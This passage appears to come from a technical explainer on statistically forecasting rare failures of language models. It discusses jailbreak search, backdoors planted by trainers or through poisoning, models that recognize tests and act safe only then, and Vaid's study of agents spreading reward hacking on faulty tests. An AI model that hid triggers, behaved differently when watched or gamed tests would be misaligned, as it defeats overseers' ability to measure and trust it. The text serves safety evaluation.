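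More recently, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, tried to predict crashes from simulated near misses at five intersections in Leeds. They simulated an hour of traffic five times per intersection with each of two driver models, one that follows simple rules and one trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic. They measured how soon two vehicles would collide if neither changed course, and fitted a GPD to the shortest times. The trained model's forecasts were in line with police records from 2021 to 2023. The rule-based simulation used matching traffic volumes but allowed no meaningful forecast.

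The trained model also produced crashes of its own, but their number predicted real crash rates poorly. Liu and colleagues had expected this, because crashes are extremely rare even in the largest driving datasets, whereas near misses are common enough for a model to learn how they happen. For red teams that use a language model to write their queries, this suggests that making the queries realistic matters more than matching the number or topics of real ones.

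The agreement in Leeds is a weak test because crash records give imprecise estimates of crash rates. For example, an intersection with three crashes in three years has a 95% interval of 0.2 to 2.9 crashes a year, so two forecasts that differ by a factor of ten can both agree with its record.

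## Adaptive attackers, hidden triggers and changing conditions

Forecasts for language models are useful only when testing resembles deployment, just as the traffic forecasts in Leeds were useful only when the simulated drivers behaved like real ones. The language model forecasts assume that test and deployment queries are independent draws from one distribution. In practice, attackers search for queries that work, some failures do not show up in ordinary scores, agents copy each other, and both the model and its uses change after release.

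### Attackers who search

The simplest search is to draw many queries and use only the riskiest one. If each of n attackers does this with 100 queries from the test source, the worst of the n attacks is the highest of 100n draws, so the team can make its forecast for 100n queries. In the earlier two-point example, this raises the forecast for 100,000 attacks from 0.32 to 0.75. The number of tries acts as ρ, the limit on how much more likely a deployment query is than a test query to exceed a high score.

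An optimizer has no such limit, because it uses the result of each attempt to choose the next. A random string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about a 10⁻⁹⁴ chance of matching any particular string, so random sampling would almost certainly never produce a given jailbreak that an optimizer might find.

Researchers faced this problem earlier with image classifiers, which can mislabel an image after a change too small for people to notice. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) used extreme value theory to cover all possible attacks at once. Let g be the classifier's score for its current label minus its score for the label the attacker wants. The attack succeeds when g falls to zero. If g changes by at most L per unit of distance anywhere near the image, no change smaller than g/L can succeed, however the attacker searches. With g = 10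 and L = 20, the attacker has to change the image by at least 0.5.

L, the steepest slope of g within a given distance of the image, is hard to find. Weng and colleagues drew 500 batches of 1,024 random points around each image, computed the slope at every point and kept the steepest from each batch. They fitted a Weibull-type distribution to the 500 maxima and took its upper endpoint as L. They called the resulting robustness score CLEVER.

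A successful attack shows that a change of its size is enough to fool the classifier, so a true lower bound on the change needed can't be larger. For two of three large classifiers, at most 4% of images had a CLEVER estimate larger than the change found by a strong attack. For the third, Inception-v3, 15% to 25% of images did, depending on the label the attacker wanted, though the excess was usually small. The Weibull fit had passed a goodness-of-fit test for nearly every image.

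Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Suppose a classifier first rounds every pixel value to one of a few hundred levels. Its output is then flat almost everywhere, with jumps between levels. Random points almost always land on the flat parts, so CLEVER measures a slope of zero and rates the classifier as extremely robust, even though an attacker can fool it almost as easily as without the rounding.

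CLEVER's theory excludes functions that jump, but Goodfellow showed that very steep ramps have the same effect as jumps. In one dimension, if the ramps cover one ten-millionth of the range, all 512,000 sampled points will miss them about 95% of the time. Such a miss is an occupancy error, since the sample contains none of the rare points that matter. Researchers use the term gradient masking when a network's useful slopes are hidden, whether or not anyone intended it.

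In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied that evaluators normally know how a network processes its input, so they can compute the slopes as if the rounding step left the image unchanged. With this correction, rounding the colors of images more coarsely no longer made a 121-layer classifier look safer. For the easiest target labels, its average score fell from 0.142 to 0.102. The correction works for masking that the evaluator knows about, which Goodfellow had already allowed for. He was more concerned about numerical errors that distort the score without warning.

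Both CLEVER and this exchange are today of historical interest. Researchers now assess image classifiers mainly with attacks designed to defeat each classifier's defense, and for some networks they can prove that no change to an image below a given size will cause a misclassification. Developers of language models mostly rely on human and automated attackers that adapt over many attempts.

A team can still make statistical forecasts about such attackers if it samples whole attacks instead of single queries. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes treating a red team as a process that generates inputs, and estimating the probability that this process finds a catastrophic one. For example, a team could run an automated attack 300 times from independent starting points, with the same budget each time. If no run succeeds, the rule of three bounds the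 success probability of another run at 1%. If each run logs its highest elicitation probability, the team can fit a GEV to these maxima and forecast the highest value across 10,000 runs. These numbers hold only for the stated attack and budget, not for an attacker with a better optimizer.

Teams should also run the strongest search they can and compare its result with the forecast. If an optimizer finds a query with an elicitation probability of 0.9, the worst case is at least 0.9, even if the forecast was lower. If the search finds no such query, the worst case could still be that high.

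Some methods use search to estimate probabilities directly. One of Wu and Hilton's importance samplers, described in the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, adapts a jailbreak optimizer to search for inputs by replacing one token at a time. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) apply a related idea to answers, repeatedly shifting sampling effort toward unfinished answers that seem likely to end in the rare event. Their method does not require training a second model.

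### Failures without near misses

In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. This trigger would not show up in ordinary test scores, and neither would a secret password.

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, argues that sampling and search can both miss such triggers because they need to find an example of the failure. In its example, an AI engineering assistant must never propose anything that causes large-scale harm, and a detector flags such proposals. The red team may find no harmful proposal because it did not consider some inputs that users try, because it has fewer resources than attackers, or because the model behaves well whenever an input looks like a test.

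The center therefore wants to estimate the probability of failure from the model's internal workings. Suppose the detector flags a proposal only if 20 internal features are active together, and each is active for one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. This calculation requires no examples of harmful proposals, but it relies heavily on assuming independence. If all 20 features had one common cause, the probability could be as high as 1/100.

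The center gives a counterexample to its simplest method, which models a network one layer at a time. A network computes a complicated yes/no property of its input, computes it again in the next layer and checks whether the two answers agree. The answers always agree, but the method doesn't account for the connection between them. It treats them as independent coin tosses and estimates a 50% chance of agreement.

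Progress so far has been on networks much simpler than a deployed language model. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a way to estimate a network's average output more accurately than sampling does, without running the network. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that this approach can also beat sampling for some rare events. However, these networks have random weights, and the center calls the result an early step toward handling trained ones.

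Whoever trains a model can also hide a trigger in it on purpose. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, describe a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company builds in a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by slightly changing a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount. Working out the right change requires a secret key.

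One of their constructions uses digital signatures and works for any classifier. They prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ. So no practical tail forecast based on the classifier's answers can reveal the backdoor. If the forecasts for the two classifiers differed noticeably, some test query must have received different answers, and the forecaster would have found an input that is infeasible to find.

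A second group of constructions stays hidden even from someone who can read all the weights and training data, but it covers only a few simple types of network. The results show that a tail estimate indicating low risk can't establish that a model from an untrusted source is safe. They concern classifiers and a dishonest trainer, so they don't imply that ordinary training produces undetectable triggers.

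Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on a weaker attacker, who can only plant a trigger through the labels of poisoned training examples. Because the model has to learn the trigger from those examples, a defender with as many labeled examples, access to the model's weights and knowledge of the training procedure can learn it too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could reconstruct every effective backdoor. However, the defender needs examples of triggered inputs, which a red team that has never seen the trigger doesn't have, so the result is more useful after an incident than before one.

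If a team can name a rare kind of input, it can test that kind separately, which statisticians call *stratification*. For example, the team can write 1,000 queries set in a future year, fit a separate tail and forecast for the number of such queries expected in deployment. This removes the occupancy error for the kinds of input that the team has thought of. An optimized search may find other kinds if the model's scores indicate which direction to search, which they don't for a cryptographic trigger.

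### Models that recognize tests

The test itself can also be a trigger. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs that the model recognized it was being evaluated. Even partial recognition could distort a forecast, although recognizing a test does not prove that a model behaves differently in it.

Suppose a model recognizes the test in nine out of ten answers and always behaves safely in those answers. Every measured elicitation probability is then a tenth of the true one. In the two-point example, the measured values of 0.01 and 0.0001 would correspond to 0.1 and 0.001 in deployment. The forecast worst-query risk for 100,000 queries should be 0.77 instead of the 0.32 obtained from the measured values. If the model always recognizes the test, the scores contain no information about its behavior in deployment.

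According to the Alignment Research Center, a model that pretends to be safe will occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity, which makes its probability of catastrophic behavior in tests higher than a benign model's. A sufficiently sensitive estimate could detect the difference even if no sampled answer was catastrophic. But the center notes that this can fail if the model expects a particular future input that the testers can't produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle.

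The most direct check is to continue the estimation in deployment, where conversations do not look like tests. Suppose 5% of 1,000 test answers and 8% of 1,000 real answers score above the same threshold. The gap is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance, but real users may ask riskier questions. The team can find out by sending the same real queries through the test setup. If the gap remains, the test setup is responsible.

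### Failures that come in clusters

Even if every query comes from the right distribution, one failure may make another more likely. Auld and Papastathopoulos (2019), in *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences*, explain how statisticians measure this with the *extremal index* θ, a number from 0 to 1. For a sequence of scores whose behavior does not change over time and whose distant parts are nearly independent, the formula for the maximum at high levels x becomes

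Pr(Mₙ ≤ x) ≈ F(x)^(θn)

Independent scores have an extremal index θ of 1. When θ is positive, high scores arrive in clusters with an average size of 1/θ. *Some variations on the extremal index* (2021) gives an example in which extremes typically come in threes and θ is 1/3.

For a given F, the probability that at least one query exceeds the return level falls from 63% to 28% when θ = 1/3. But exceedances then come in clusters of three on average, so deployments that do have failures tend to have more of them. Clustering also makes a test less informative than the same number of independent queries would be. If 100 exceedances form only 33 clusters, the standard error of ξ may rise from 0.10 to about 0.17.

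To estimate θ, a team can divide the number of clusters by the number of exceedances. It has to decide when a cluster ends, for instance after a fixed number of consecutive scores below the threshold. Suppose queries 3, 4, 6, 40 and 41 exceed the threshold. If one lower score ends a cluster, there are three clusters and the estimate is 0.6. If five consecutive lower scores are needed, there are two clusters and the estimate is 0.4. Auld and Papastathopoulos note that the estimate is sensitive to this choice.

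They also extend the theory to sequences in which the clustering changes but the distribution of single scores stays the same. In these sequences, θ is the average of the local values. If half of a model's queries come from separate chats with θ = 1 and half from agents working in teams with θ = 1/3, the average is 2/3. A shift toward teamwork would lower the average further, but a test of single queries would not detect the shift.

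*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured how cheating spreads among agents. The agents solved programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass, and they were told not to write code around it. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were honest. The other 191 agents, all running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, saw the latest code of six neighbors. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

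When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters on one problem rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later, or about 57 of the 191 agents. If each agent had cheated independently at the 2% rate, about four would have cheated.

Neighbors might also cheat at similar rates because they work on the same tempting problem. Vaid's controlled experiments show that influence matters too. Adding one accepted cheat to a team's shared record raised gpt-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat in any of the 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so the strength of the effect depends on the model.

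On a second problem, Vaid found no cheating among 3,055 agents, but this total counts each agent once in each of four rounds. With 191 agents per network, it comes from only four networks. Seeing no cheating in four networks only shows, at 95% confidence, that cheating spreads in at most 53% of networks. If the 3,055 observations were independent draws, the rule of three would bound the cheating rate at 0.1%.

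In a 2026 incident, OpenAI agents used exploits that other agents had suggested. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says that bad behavior seems to have spread through the swarm, but that how strongly it spread is unclear. The agents probably found their shared message board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. Imitation and a shared tendency to cheat would each break the independence that a forecast assumes.

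The extremal index is hard to apply to such networks. *Extremal properties of evolving networks* (2022) points out that a graph has no natural order of nodes, so it is unclear where one cluster ends and the next begins. It is simpler to treat each whole network as one draw and use the number of cheaters as its score. This allows any dependence within a network, but each score then requires hundreds of agent runs.

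### Changes after release

Even small changes to a system can shift the tail. In Vaid's experiments, single agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Agents in teams, with neither that sentence nor a record of earlier work to copy, cheated in 4 of 68. A forecast made before such a change may not hold after it.

If the tail is exponential, adding c to every score has the same effect on the maximum as multiplying the number of queries by e^(c/σ). In the two-point example, an update that raises every elicitation score by 0.69 would increase the riskiest test query's probability from 0.01 to 0.1 and shift the forecast as much as a tenfold increase in queries. Rerunning the test queries after the update measures such a shift, but a change in the shape of the tail requires a new fit.

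Stratification helps when users change what they ask for. Suppose the 1,000 test queries in the example all concern coding, which makes up 1% of a deployment of ten million queries. The forecast for these 100,000 coding queries is 0.32. If coding grows to 10% of the same deployment, the forecast rises to 0.56. The team can update the forecast without new tests, as long as coding queries stay as risky as before.

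To detect changes that nobody anticipated, a developer has to keep scoring real queries, as Jones and colleagues suggest. A sample of 1,000 queries will almost certainly reveal a change in the lower part of the tail, such as the share of scores above a threshold doubling from 5% to 10%. Changes in the far tail take much longer to detect. Suppose one query in a million used to exceed some dangerous level and two in a million now do. Ten million scored queries should contain about 20 exceedances instead of 10, which is enough to detect this about 84% of the time with a 5% risk of a false alarm. By then the dangerous outputs have already reached users, unless the developer scores answers before sending them.
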